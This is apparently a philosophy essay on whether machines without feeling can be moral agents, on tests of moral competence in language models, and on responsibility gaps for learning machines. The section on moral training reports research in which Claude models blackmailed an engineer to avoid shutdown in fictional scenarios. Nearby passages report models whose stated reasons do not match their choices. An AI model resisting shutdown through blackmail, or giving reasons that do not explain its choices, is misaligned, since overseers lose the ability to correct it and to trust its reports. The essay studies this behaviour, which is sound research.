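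Levy replies that a psychopath's contempt is more limited than it appears. Harming a person can disrupt the plans and projects she has built her life around, and to grasp that, an agent has to understand what it is to have such a life. Levy cites evidence that many psychopaths are bad at "mental time travel", the ability to relive past episodes and imagine oneself in the future. He argues that someone who cannot do this cannot fully understand what a person is, and so cannot intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer, though they can intend to cause distress, as people sometimes do to animals.

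Levy admits that some of this evidence is indirect. One of the studies he cites did not focus on psychopaths, and psychopaths with successful careers seem to have less trouble with mental time travel. Besides, we blame people severely for tormenting animals, so an intention to cause distress already deserves considerable blame.

But Levy mostly argues that psychopaths deserve less blame, not that they deserve none, and Talbert's argument does not count against that weaker claim. A psychopath's contempt can be real and still be less culpable than that of someone who understood what he was doing. Like the man with the brutal upbringing in Watson's example, a psychopath may have a cruel character without being fully accountable for his cruelty.

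### Semler's robot

Psychopaths lack some feelings, but a machine might lack all of them. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines computer scientists recruiting philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it sophisticated capacities, but not phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. If the robot touches a hot stove, it can pull its hand away and remember to avoid the stove, but it will feel no pain. It can still have access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of the system is available to other parts for memory and reasoning. Semler thinks moral agency requires access consciousness, but she argues that a robot without phenomenal consciousness could still have four capacities necessary for moral agency.

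The robot must be able to act for reasons, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, though having that belief doesn't feel like anything. In another example, Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of longing. On a popular account, a state is a desire if it combines with beliefs to produce action. Having an intention means having a plan, which need not feel like anything either.

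Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, so their examples show only that a particular belief or desire need not be conscious. Semler extends the point to a robot without consciousness by relying on the most popular theories of belief, which define it by internal representations, patterns of behaviour, or causal connections with other states. None of these definitions mentions feeling, though someone who thinks that a mind must be conscious will regard this as a fault in the theories.

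Moral agents also need moral concepts, such as wrongness, equality and pain. Toddlers can act, but Semler does not count them as moral agents because they lack these concepts. In her view, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. For moral concepts, this plausibly includes distinguishing moral norms from conventional ones, the ability Blair tested.

Pain seems the most difficult concept for a robot that will never feel any. Semler points out that someone can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched it, and that we can think about another person's pain without feeling it. The robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain affects how they behave, and that causing it is bad. That would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

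The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno doubts that such knowledge is enough. He argues that a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of everything she touches would still miss the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on how colours look. In his view, an agent without moral emotions would similarly miss part of the meaning of "wrong". Semler replies that the blind woman still has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue makes people calm, and even why.

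Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a quick route that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the quick route, and change his plans accordingly. The first two abilities roughly match Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity, and the third matches their reactivity. Feelings often help people do this quickly, but fear and self-interest also cause mistakes.

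A robot could learn about the bystander from a camera or a description. Semler thinks that if the robot believes helping a stranger is right, and wants to do what is right, it acts for a moral reason when it helps the bystander.

Someone could respond to moral reasons by looking them up in a rulebook, without seeing why they are reasons. He would lack moral understanding. Semler uses Alison Hills's account of the abilities this understanding involves, which include following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining why in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion about similar cases. Suppose a robot has learned that it is wrong to read a woman's diary without her permission. If it understands why, it should be able to work out that it is also wrong to read her messages, and that it may read them if she asks it to.

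Semler denies that this kind of understanding requires first-hand experience. Mel does not understand depression just because she has been sad, and a depressed friend might fairly criticise her for implying otherwise. A person who has never been a refugee can still understand why it matters that someone else is one. We can also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although nobody can imagine what its suffering is like.

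The people in these examples are all conscious, and an opponent can say that their moral competence builds on some basic experience of pleasure and pain. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She also accepts that her argument will not convince people whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central place, as Strawson's does. She concludes that defenders of a consciousness requirement must explain what feeling adds.

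She does not think anyone has built the robot yet. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that the AI systems of the time had no mental states and only minimal moral competence. She also thinks even a robot that was a full moral agent could not play every role people play in the moral community, because it would not be conscious.

### Himma and Véliz on why feeling matters

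In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma bases moral agency on free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. A man who becomes helplessly violent after being injected with a drug, for example, does not choose freely. Knowledge of right and wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as that it is wrong to harm innocent people, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly to clear cases.

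Himma acknowledges that none of these conditions explicitly mentions consciousness, but thinks it reasonable to believe that they all presuppose it. He argues from the link between praise and pride, and between censure and shame. This argument seems to be more about how we should treat a moral agent than about what makes something one. Semler accepts that praising her robot to make it happy would be pointless, but maintains that it could still deserve the praise.

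In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) discusses zombies, which in the philosophy of mind are imaginary creatures that are physically identical to human beings and behave in the same way, but have no experiences. A moral zombie could give to charity, betray its friends and apologise to them without ever feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that without such feelings it could do good and harm, as the weather can, but could not be a moral agent. She regards algorithms as something like moral zombies, although they can do only some of the things that people do.

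Véliz imagines a woman who asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. Even if the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain and does not know what it means to inflict it. Véliz thinks an agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, though it need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour.

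She also agrees with David Hume that beliefs alone cannot motivate us to act morally. When we consider hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch, which helps hold us back. For a machine that feels nothing, values would be at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. She wrote that people can programme an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. Today's language models often change their answers and plans when a user gives them an argument. This does not refute her, since a moral zombie would also behave as if an argument had persuaded it. But she can no longer rely on this difference in behaviour, so her case has to rest on the lack of feeling.

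Véliz also shares Schmitz and Bryson's worry that treating machines as moral agents lets people escape blame, but that worry does not help decide whether Semler's robot would understand harm.

### Tollon and the problem of other minds

One reply to Véliz is that nobody could check whether a machine meets her requirement. Tollon makes this point in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019) against Deborah Johnson, who argued that moral agents must have internal mental states such as intentions. We cannot observe other people's experiences directly, so we infer them from what people say and do. Tollon argues that if moral agency required proof of internal mental states, we could not attribute it to other humans either. He therefore wants to judge machines by their observable behaviour, as we do people.

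Barrow (2022) raises the same worry about sentience in *Moral Zombies*, a summary of Véliz's paper. Véliz responds that we cannot prove that rocks are not sentient either, so anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient has to supply the evidence. Barrow answers that algorithms, unlike rocks, affect people's lives independently of human beings, so a mistake about algorithms would matter more.

The problem of other minds makes Véliz's requirement hard to apply, but it does not show that the requirement is wrong. To convict someone of murder, a jury may have to decide what he intended, although nobody can observe an intention. With other people, we also have evidence beyond their behaviour, because their brains and bodies are like our own, but we lack that evidence with a robot. If its designers trained it on human apologies, we would expect it to say it was sorry whether or not it felt anything.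 Tollon's argument therefore shows at most that we might never know whether a machine was a moral agent in Véliz's sense.

Tollon also appeals to the example of psychopaths, whom we imprison for their crimes to protect everyone else, even if they cannot appreciate why we are punishing them and may never improve. He suggests that we could similarly hold a machine responsible by reprogramming it or switching it off. But we can protect people from someone without regarding him as responsible, as when we quarantine people with infectious diseases, who have done nothing wrong. Locking up a psychopath only because he is dangerous belongs to what Strawson called the objective attitude, and so does switching off a machine. Tollon concedes that philosophers dispute whether psychopaths are responsible at all.

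### Whether psychopaths are evidence for either side

Semler and Véliz could agree about everything the robot does and still disagree about whether the woman's pain can matter to an agent that feels nothing. The robot might take its foot off her toes, explain why it should have been more careful, and offer to pay for an X-ray. Semler defines a desire by what it does, so a robot can want other people to be well, and act on that desire, without feeling anything for them. Véliz thinks valuing something requires feeling, so in her view the robot does not value the woman's welfare, however reliably it protects her.

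Psychopaths seem at first to support Véliz's view. They are often intelligent and know the rules, but they lack certain emotions, and other people's pain does not seem to stop them. Véliz cites research that found that psychopaths' tolerance of pain correlates with their callousness. Young and colleagues found that psychopaths are lenient about accidents, which also fits her view.

But psychopaths are conscious and feel pleasure and pain, so they cannot show what a being without any experience would be capable of. Véliz accepts that they are sentient, and replies that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, since moral emotions such as compassion and guilt may be necessary too. Psychopaths are then compatible with her view, but they are not evidence that sentience is necessary. At most, they suggest that human beings usually come to care about others by sharing their feelings.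 Semler can accept this, because she thinks feeling is one of several ways to acquire moral understanding.

A lack of feeling may not be why psychopaths behave badly. Semler mentions their wide-ranging problems with rational self-control as another possible explanation. She also thinks they might be moral agents after all, but bad ones who understand what morality requires and choose to ignore it. Psychopaths also have selfish desires that they can satisfy at other people's expense, whereas designers need not give a robot such desires.

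The experiments do not give Semler much support either. They suggest that an intelligent person can learn to sort right acts from wrong ones without normal empathy. But her robot must also treat the wrongness of an act as a reason not to do it, and psychopaths who sort acts correctly often seem not to. This is discouraging for her view because psychopaths are among the closest examples we have of agents who can work out what other people feel without sharing it.

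Philosophers have also compared psychopaths with autistic people. Jeanette Kennett argued that empathy is unnecessary for moral agency, because autistic people lack it and still make moral judgements. Elisa Aaltola answered by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person is feeling, from affective empathy, the ability to share the feeling. According to research Semler cites, autistic people are low in cognitive empathy but high in affective empathy, while psychopaths are the reverse. Aaltola concluded that moral agency needs affective empathy.

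This comparison supports Véliz better than psychopaths alone do, but it still compares two groups of conscious people who differ in many other ways. A more useful case would be someone who never shared other people's feelings but had good self-control and wanted them to do well. If he treated them considerately for their own sake, affective empathy would look unnecessary. But he would be conscious, so Véliz could still say that his own experience of pain gave him the understanding he needed.

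Only a machine could be a case without any consciousness, and its behaviour alone would not settle the dispute. If a robot treated people considerately for many years, Semler could take this as evidence of moral agency, while Véliz could call the robot a convincing zombie. But both would require a machine to recognise what matters morally in a new situation and change its conduct accordingly before they accepted it as a moral agent. Researchers can test for those abilities without first finding out whether the machine feels anything.

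## Tests of moral competence in language models

Most machines that researchers have tested for moral abilities are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text, and then trains it further to give answers that people rate highly. By then the model has processed nearly every famous moral dilemma and much of what people have written about each one. If it answers a dilemma sensibly, it may have identified what matters in the case or reproduced what somebody else wrote.

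In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues set out how to distinguish a model's moral performance from its moral competence, which requires that it base its outputs on morally relevant considerations. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind and the philosopher Joshua May, whose university describes the work in UAB Reporter (2026). May does not believe that current AI systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

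*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the contrast to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it. A tired speaker may garble a sentence even though she knows the grammar. Haas and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which the performance is excellent but the knowledge may be missing.

Knowing which considerations a model's answers depend on is useful in practice, because nobody can check in advance how the model will respond to every patient or customer it will deal with. This knowledge gives us some basis for predicting what it will do in untested cases.

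### Why competence is hard to test

Haas and colleagues name three difficulties, one of which they call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as the risk that a model imitates moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Textbook dilemmas cannot expose imitation by a model that has memorised them, so Haas and colleagues want adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar cases designed to make an imitator fail.

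One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who is also the child's half-brother, which could happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son and the son's wife. Nobody has committed incest, but the case is similar enough that a model that only matched words to familiar verdicts might condemn it as incest.

Another difficulty is moral multidimensionality: whether an act is wrong depends on many considerations at once. Lying to your husband is usually wrong, but not if you are getting him to his surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Evaluators can therefore change the details of a case one at a time and check that a model's answer changes when, and only when, it should. Such tests can be confirmatory, because they can provide evidence of competence as well as expose its absence.

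The remaining difficulty is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so many questions have no single answer to mark a model against. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test could remove this problem, and suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

### One dilemma in five versions

Suppose Marta has promised to drive her brother to the airport. As she is leaving, her neighbour falls off a ladder and seems to have broken his leg, and no ambulance can come for two hours. An evaluator asks three imaginary models whether Marta should take her neighbour to hospital or her brother to the airport. The evaluator then changes one detail of the original story at a time.

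| Version | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | Hospital | Airport | Hospital |
| The airport option comes first | Hospital | Airport | Hospital |
| A full stop replaces the question mark | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| The neighbour's wife is there and can drive him | Airport | Airport | Hospital |

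Only the wife's offer is morally relevant. It removes Marta's main reason for breaking her promise, so the answer should change in that version and in no other. Model X's answers fit this pattern and count in favour of competence. Model Y also gives the right answer when the wife can drive, but it had already switched to the airport because of a label, so its last answer is very weak evidence of competence.

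Model Z would get full marks for consistency. Its mistake appears only in the last version, where it seems to respond to the broken leg rather than to whether the neighbour needs Marta's help. A test that varied only labels, order and punctuation would rank it equal with Model X.

Model X could still be an imitator that has learned to change its answer whenever somebody else offers to help. The evaluator can test this by adding that the wife has been drinking, which should change the answer back to the hospital. She can also ask for reasons and check whether they include the wife's offer. Some relevant details, such as the brother losing £300 if he misses his flight, should make the decision closer without reversing it.

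Language models usually generate their words partly at random, so a test needs several answers to each version. If a model chose the hospital 18 times out of 20 with one set of labels and 17 times with the other, the labels probably made no difference, but a drop from 18 to 5 would almost certainly be due to the labels.

Real models have failed in the way Model Y does. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift models' answers to moral questions. They concluded that earlier research comparing the moral judgements of models and people could not be upheld. Haas and colleagues mention a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

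### When nobody points out what matters

Even a carefully varied dilemma does some of the work for the model. The story about Marta mentions a promise and a broken leg, and leaves out the colour of her car. In real life, nobody has edited the situation in this way. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this editing helps, and divided moral competence into five dimensions:

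- Identifying the morally relevant features of a situation.
- Weighting them by importance.
- Giving moral reasons why each feature matters.
- Combining the reasons into an overall judgement.
- Recognising what further information would help.

In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues used twelve short stories from published collections. In one, a technology reviewer finds that a company's product is "potentially harmful to users" and wonders whether to say so, so the reader can see immediately what is at stake. Six models and members of the public answered five questions about each story, one for each of the five dimensions. Another 590 people judged which of two answers was better on each dimension.

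The six models did at least as well as the public on all five dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-4o did significantly better on four of them, and four of the six models did significantly better at identifying relevant features.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote twelve new stories based on unpublished accounts, removing morally loaded words and adding irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers to answer, and 586 new people to compare the answers. This time three of the models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and two of those also did worse at weighting it. The other three models did about as well as the public. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

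These differences are smaller than they may sound. Kilov and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each source of answers a score, β. The chance that people prefer a source's answer to one from a member of the public is 1/(1 + e^−β). On identifying relevant features, GPT-4o scored 0.33 in the first experiment, so people would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst result in the second experiment, −0.35, which corresponds to about 41 per cent.

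It is also hard to say what caused the change. The new stories buried the relevant features, but the models also could not have seen them in training, so memorisation may explain part of their earlier success. Most of the people judging the answers came from North America in the first experiment and from Britain in the second. In both experiments, Kilov and colleagues compared the best of several human answers to each story with each model's first answer, which put the models at a disadvantage.

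The philosophers did no better than the public on any dimension. This may be because expertise in moral philosophy does not help with everyday situations, or because the judges could not recognise a better answer. In the second case, the judges' preferences are also a doubtful measure of the models' moral skill.

All six models are from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are out of date. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that today's best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and that they seem to have the moral perception that earlier systems lacked. The second experiment's method is still useful, because a good answer to a clearly stated dilemma does not show whether the model would have noticed the problem by itself.

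### What 69 studies left out

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one examined the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of online workers. A model could do well on such a test just by predicting what people say. Kilov and colleagues compare such a model to a program that predicts how people answer arithmetic questions, which would repeat people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

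Other abilities received much less attention:

| What the researchers tested or provided | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| The quality of the model's reasoning | 27 |
| Whether a verdict was reasonable, even if it did not match a reference answer | 10 |
| Whether the model knew that it needed more information | 3 |
| A raw stream of information in which the model had to find what mattered | 1 |
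| Whether the reasons a model gave were the real basis of its verdict | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues doubt that researchers should look for one correct answer to most moral questions, because reasonable people disagree about them. A majority vote does not solve this, since majority judgements can contradict one another, as the ferry directors' did. Snoswell and colleagues propose that we expect from a model what we expect from one another: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons for them, consistency across similar cases, and mistakes that a reasonable person might make.

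The zero in the last row is the most serious gap for anyone interested in competence. If a model decides that Marta should go to the hospital because that option came first, and then writes a moving paragraph about the neighbour's pain, the paragraph does not explain the decision. Later studies have begun to examine reasoning more closely. *MOREBENCH* (2025), for example, scores how a model reaches its decision as well as the decision itself. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that models met 77.5 per cent of its criteria for avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of its criteria for logical reasoning. But even a well-argued justification may have had no influence on the decision.

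### Results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 suggest different conclusions about the moral competence of language models. One of them, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, describes a test of whether morally irrelevant changes to a case affect which features a model picks out as morally relevant. The researchers gave eight current models 1,000 cases from four areas of social life and made three kinds of morally irrelevant changes to them. The models often listed a different number of features after a change, but the meaning of the features stayed much the same.

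This is better than Oh and Demberg's results would suggest, but the measures differ, since a model could list the same features and still change its verdict. Model Z would do well on such tests, which the researchers caution are better at detecting failure than at certifying success.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) is less encouraging. It classifies the explanations of 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Most people reason mainly at the middle stages, but the models overwhelmingly used the language of Stages 5 and 6, regardless of their size or the wording of the question, and with almost no variation between dilemmas. Some models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

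The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that models pick up the language of mature moral reasoning from the training meant to make them behave well. They admit that their evidence for this cause is only correlational. Elevated language is not a fault in itself, since a saint might always use it. The mismatch between justification and choice is more worrying, because it suggests that the stated reasons do not affect the choice. It resembles the mismatch in the students with psychopathic traits, who judged a harmful act as other students did but were more willing to do it. Only some of the 13 models showed this mismatch, so it does not seem to be unavoidable in language models.

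The researchers propose a direct test, using dilemmas in which the answer that sounds most high-minded is wrong. A model whose choices depend on its reasons should reject that answer.

Written reasons may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Evaluators can still change the details of a case and check how the answer changes, since this method does not depend on the model's written reasons.

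### Whether moral training carries over

Moral understanding should extend to new cases, as in Semler's example of the diary and the messages. Researchers can look for this in a model by training it on one kind of situation and testing it on a very different kind.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

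They then changed the examples so that the assistant more often discussed its ethical reasons for resisting. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much training text. The earlier examples, which showed the model what to do but mostly without the reasons, had reduced the rate much less.

Kutasov and colleagues achieved the same improvement with training that resembled the test even less and used one twenty-eighth of the text. In these training examples, a user faces the dilemma and might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The assistant only gives advice, replying thoughtfully and in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. The test, however, required the model to act on its own. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

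The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice in the examples, not just on practice with ethical subjects. Claude had rewritten each draft reply to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers left out that step, the model misbehaved in 19 per cent of cases.

This looks like modest evidence of moral competence. If the model had learned only which actions to avoid in which scenarios, advice to a user in a different situation should not have helped it much. A model that had learned why deceiving people is wrong, for example, could apply that to its own conduct.

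But the researchers also found that, before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in one scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name is as irrelevant to whether sabotage is wrong as a label is to Marta's dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. Training on the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The training may therefore have changed which character the model plays, without giving it a better grasp of the reasons.

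Both explanations can be partly true, since children also learn what is right from stories and from people they want to resemble. Researchers could compare them by repeating the test with different names after the advice training. If the model behaved well only as "Claude", that would count against competence.

Other evidence from Anthropic makes it unsafe to generalise from this success. Lindsey writes that alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like those in the test, but misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Whether moral training carries over seems to depend on how developers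 do it. A low rate of misbehaviour on a test therefore means little until we know how closely the training resembled the test.

### The argument that optimised systems cannot follow norms

If some philosophers are right, no test could show that a language model responds to moral reasons. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that systems built by optimisation cannot respond to norms, however large or capable they become. The argument is about how such systems make decisions, not whether they are conscious.

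Sarma holds that an agent governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit could justify crossing them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, even if going on would have the highest expected value. For example, a pilot whose instruments contradict each other stops relying on them because continuing to rely on them is impermissible, not because stopping has a higher expected value.

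Developers of language models usually train them to maximise a single number, the reward, which combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else the developers want. According to Sarma, this turns every boundary into something the system can trade away. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. The system also can't really stop, because a refusal is just another output that happened to score highest. Sarma thinks flattery, invented facts and insincere reasoning are the predictable results, and that training can only suppress them one at a time.

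Requiring absolute boundaries seems too strong for moral reasons in general. Marta would be a worse person if she refused to weigh her promise against a broken leg, which matters more. Some people believe that no moral rule is absolute, and we do not regard them as instruments. Absolute boundaries may be essential to some rules, such as one against torture, but an agent could respond to many moral reasons without having any absolute boundaries.

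A system with a single reward can still have boundaries that it never trades away in practice. In Sarma's example, if user satisfaction can never be worth more than 10 points, the system will never give up 100 points of accuracy for it. If the preference for accuracy is never outweighed in any situation the system can meet, Sarma's argument no longer gives a reason to expect it to break down, even though Sarma would still call it only a strong preference.

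Sarma also argues that the ability to stop must lie outside the optimising process. A system that uses reasoning to detect that its reasoning has gone wrong is relying on the faculty it doubts, and any further check would need a check of its own, and so on. Sarma concludes that the alarm must work without inference, as pain does when we pull a hand off a stove. But the regress shows only that checking has to end somewhere. An alarm that involves no reasoning can also fail, and people often realise through reasoning that they are about to do wrong.

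The most doubtful premise is that maximisation determines everything a language model does. Maximisation describes training better than it describes the trained model. In use, the model normally calculates how likely various next words are, and software selects one of them. This process doesn't calculate how much reward each answer would earn. The model has dispositions that earned reward during training, and whether these include something that works like a boundary depends on the particular model.

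Human moral capacities also came from processes that favoured something other than morality. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and children learn partly from praise and punishment. Sarma replies that evolution built mechanisms that now run by their own logic, without calculating reproductive success, and that these include parts of the brain that can override an impulse. This is a good answer for human beings, but a trained model does not calculate its reward either. If an agent produced by selection can respond to norms, then being a product of optimisation does not rule out that a machine can too.

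The comparison shows only that we have to examine language models to find out whether they have any such capacity, which Sarma's proof was supposed to make unnecessary. It does not show that they have it, since evolution also produced animals that lack it, such as mosquitoes.

The experiments count against part of Sarma's prediction. Teaching Claude to advise users improved its own conduct in scenarios very unlike the training, which should not have happened if training could only correct known violations one by one. But a misbehaviour rate near zero on three tests is not an absolute boundary, and Sarma would roughly expect training to carry over poorly, as it often does. People can still talk models into breaking their rules with cleverly worded requests. Evaluators could test Sarma's point by steadily increasing what a model stands to gain from crossing a line and checking whether it eventually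 does.

### Trust and blame

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that ranks patients for organ transplants. The model has passed every test described above, on cases it had never seen, and it acts on its judgements as well as stating them. The doctors would then have good reason to trust it with certain decisions. They could predict that it would consider a patient's chances of survival and ignore her surname, without needing to know whether it felt anything for her.

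If the model then ranked a patient wrongly and she died, it would not necessarily be fitting for her family to blame it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* separates the ability to identify and assess moral considerations from moral agency, which includes bearing responsibility. Snoswell and colleagues likewise say that in describing what a model ought to do, they are not claiming that it could be guilty of anything. The blame they have in mind would fall on the model's user or developer.

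A model that reliably acted on moral reasons would be closer to moral agency than one that only identified them, and it might satisfy List's conditions. But Véliz would still ask whether it had ever felt pain, and Hakli and Mäkelä would ask where its values came from. The tests cannot show whether a model has felt pain, and tracing the origin of its values would not settle whether that origin matters.

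An agent can also deserve blame without being trustworthy. A surgeon who operates while drunk deserves blame because she understands why she should not, but no hospital should let her treat patients.

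## A learning elevator and the argument for a responsibility gap

When a machine causes harm and is not itself a fitting target of blame, we usually look for a person who built it badly or used it carelessly. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that if the machine learns, we may find no such person even when we know all the facts.

One of his examples is an elevator in an office tower. Its control system uses reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out different actions and adjusts itself according to the results. Its target is to keep waiting and travelling times short. One day it leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a business meeting, and this costs somebody a lot of money. (Matthias doesn't say why he couldn't take the stairs.)

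Matthias imagines a tower with ninety floors and sixteen elevators, where the traffic changes constantly. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the system should learn to keep idle elevators there, and it should stop doing so when the conference ends. It can find out what works only by trying things, and some of them will work badly even though no part of the elevator has broken. He argues that errors in such a system are a precondition of learning and not merely a flaw in the product.

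### How a manual transfers control

We hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible for what happens if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker responsible if it does not. Matthias explains this rule in terms of control. The manual describes how the machine will respond to the operator's actions, so she can predict its behaviour and use it to carry out her own decisions. The manual so transfers control from the maker to the operator, and she accepts responsibility for the machine when she starts it.

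Common knowledge can serve as an unwritten manual. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because common knowledge about candles gave the man no reason to expect an explosion.

Sometimes nobody has enough control. Suppose a NASA technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for this loss. It is an accident, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance.

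He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns. Whenever it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of it and an estimate of how hard it was to cross. When its camera later records similar ground, the vehicle uses the estimate to decide whether to drive around it. This vehicle also falls into a hole, although the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible, since similar ground usually looks similar, and that the program contained no mistakes. The vehicle relied partly on pictures it had collected on Mars after the programmer finished work.

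Learning during use therefore prevents the transfer of control from maker to owner. A manual can describe the elevator as it left the factory, but the building's traffic has changed it since. The maker no longer controls how it responds to a call, and the building's owner never gained that control, because nobody could have written down the responses for her. Inspecting the system would not help much, since a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers and not as rules that someone could read and correct. Matthias concludes that some of the control passes to the machine's surroundings. But no passenger has it, because none of them decides how the elevator will behave.

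### The argument in steps

We can set out the argument like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some harms that learning machines cause, no human being had enough control or foresight.
3. The machine is not responsible for these harms either.
4. Someone ought to be responsible for them.
5. Therefore, these harms leave a responsibility gap.

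Premise 3 is plausible for an elevator, which does not understand why anyone's meeting matters. Premise 4 needs more support than Matthias gives it. He did not think that anyone had to be responsible for the vehicle in the sandstorm, so it is unclear why anyone should be responsible for the one that steered itself. His answer seems to depend partly on how common such harms become. Society can treat an occasional accident as bad luck, but he expected learning machines to take over more and more tasks that we would be unwilling to give up. We would then have to blame people unjustly or accept a growing number of harms for which nobody is responsible.

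Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap provides a different reason. A gap exists when a minimal agent does something that nobody is responsible for, but a human person who did the same thing would be responsible for it.

A human elevator attendant who ignored an executive's call from the 34th floor for half an hour would normally be responsible for the delay. But if her manager had ordered her to keep the average waiting time as low as possible, and she could do that only by leaving the executive waiting, she might have an excuse, and we would blame the manager. Whether the elevator leaves a responsibility gap therefore depends on how closely the imagined attendant's situation matches the elevator's.

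Himmelreich worries that the definition covers too much, because animals are minimal agents too. If a fox kills a farmer's hens, nobody is responsible, though a person who killed them would be. Few people think this shows a problem with our moral practices, so a gap may not be bad in itself. Philosophers have debated whether such gaps are bad mainly in the case of weapons. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts the wider scope and suggests that similar gaps arise whenever a car or a pet dog causes harm.

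### Foreseeing ten strandings without knowing which

Premise 2 looks strongest when we consider a single event, because nobody at the factory could have predicted that this elevator would strand this man on this day. But the maker may be able to predict a good deal about its elevators as a group.

Suppose a company has 10,000 learning elevators in use, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stranding somebody in any given year. The company should expect 10 strandings a year. If the elevators fail independently, there will be between five and fifteen strandings in about nine years out of ten, and the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000. The company can therefore be almost certain that somebody will get stranded, even though it cannot predict in which buildings.

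Unlike the company, the owner of a single building could reasonably expect that no one would ever be stranded, because her elevator has only about a 2 per cent chance of stranding anyone, even over twenty years.

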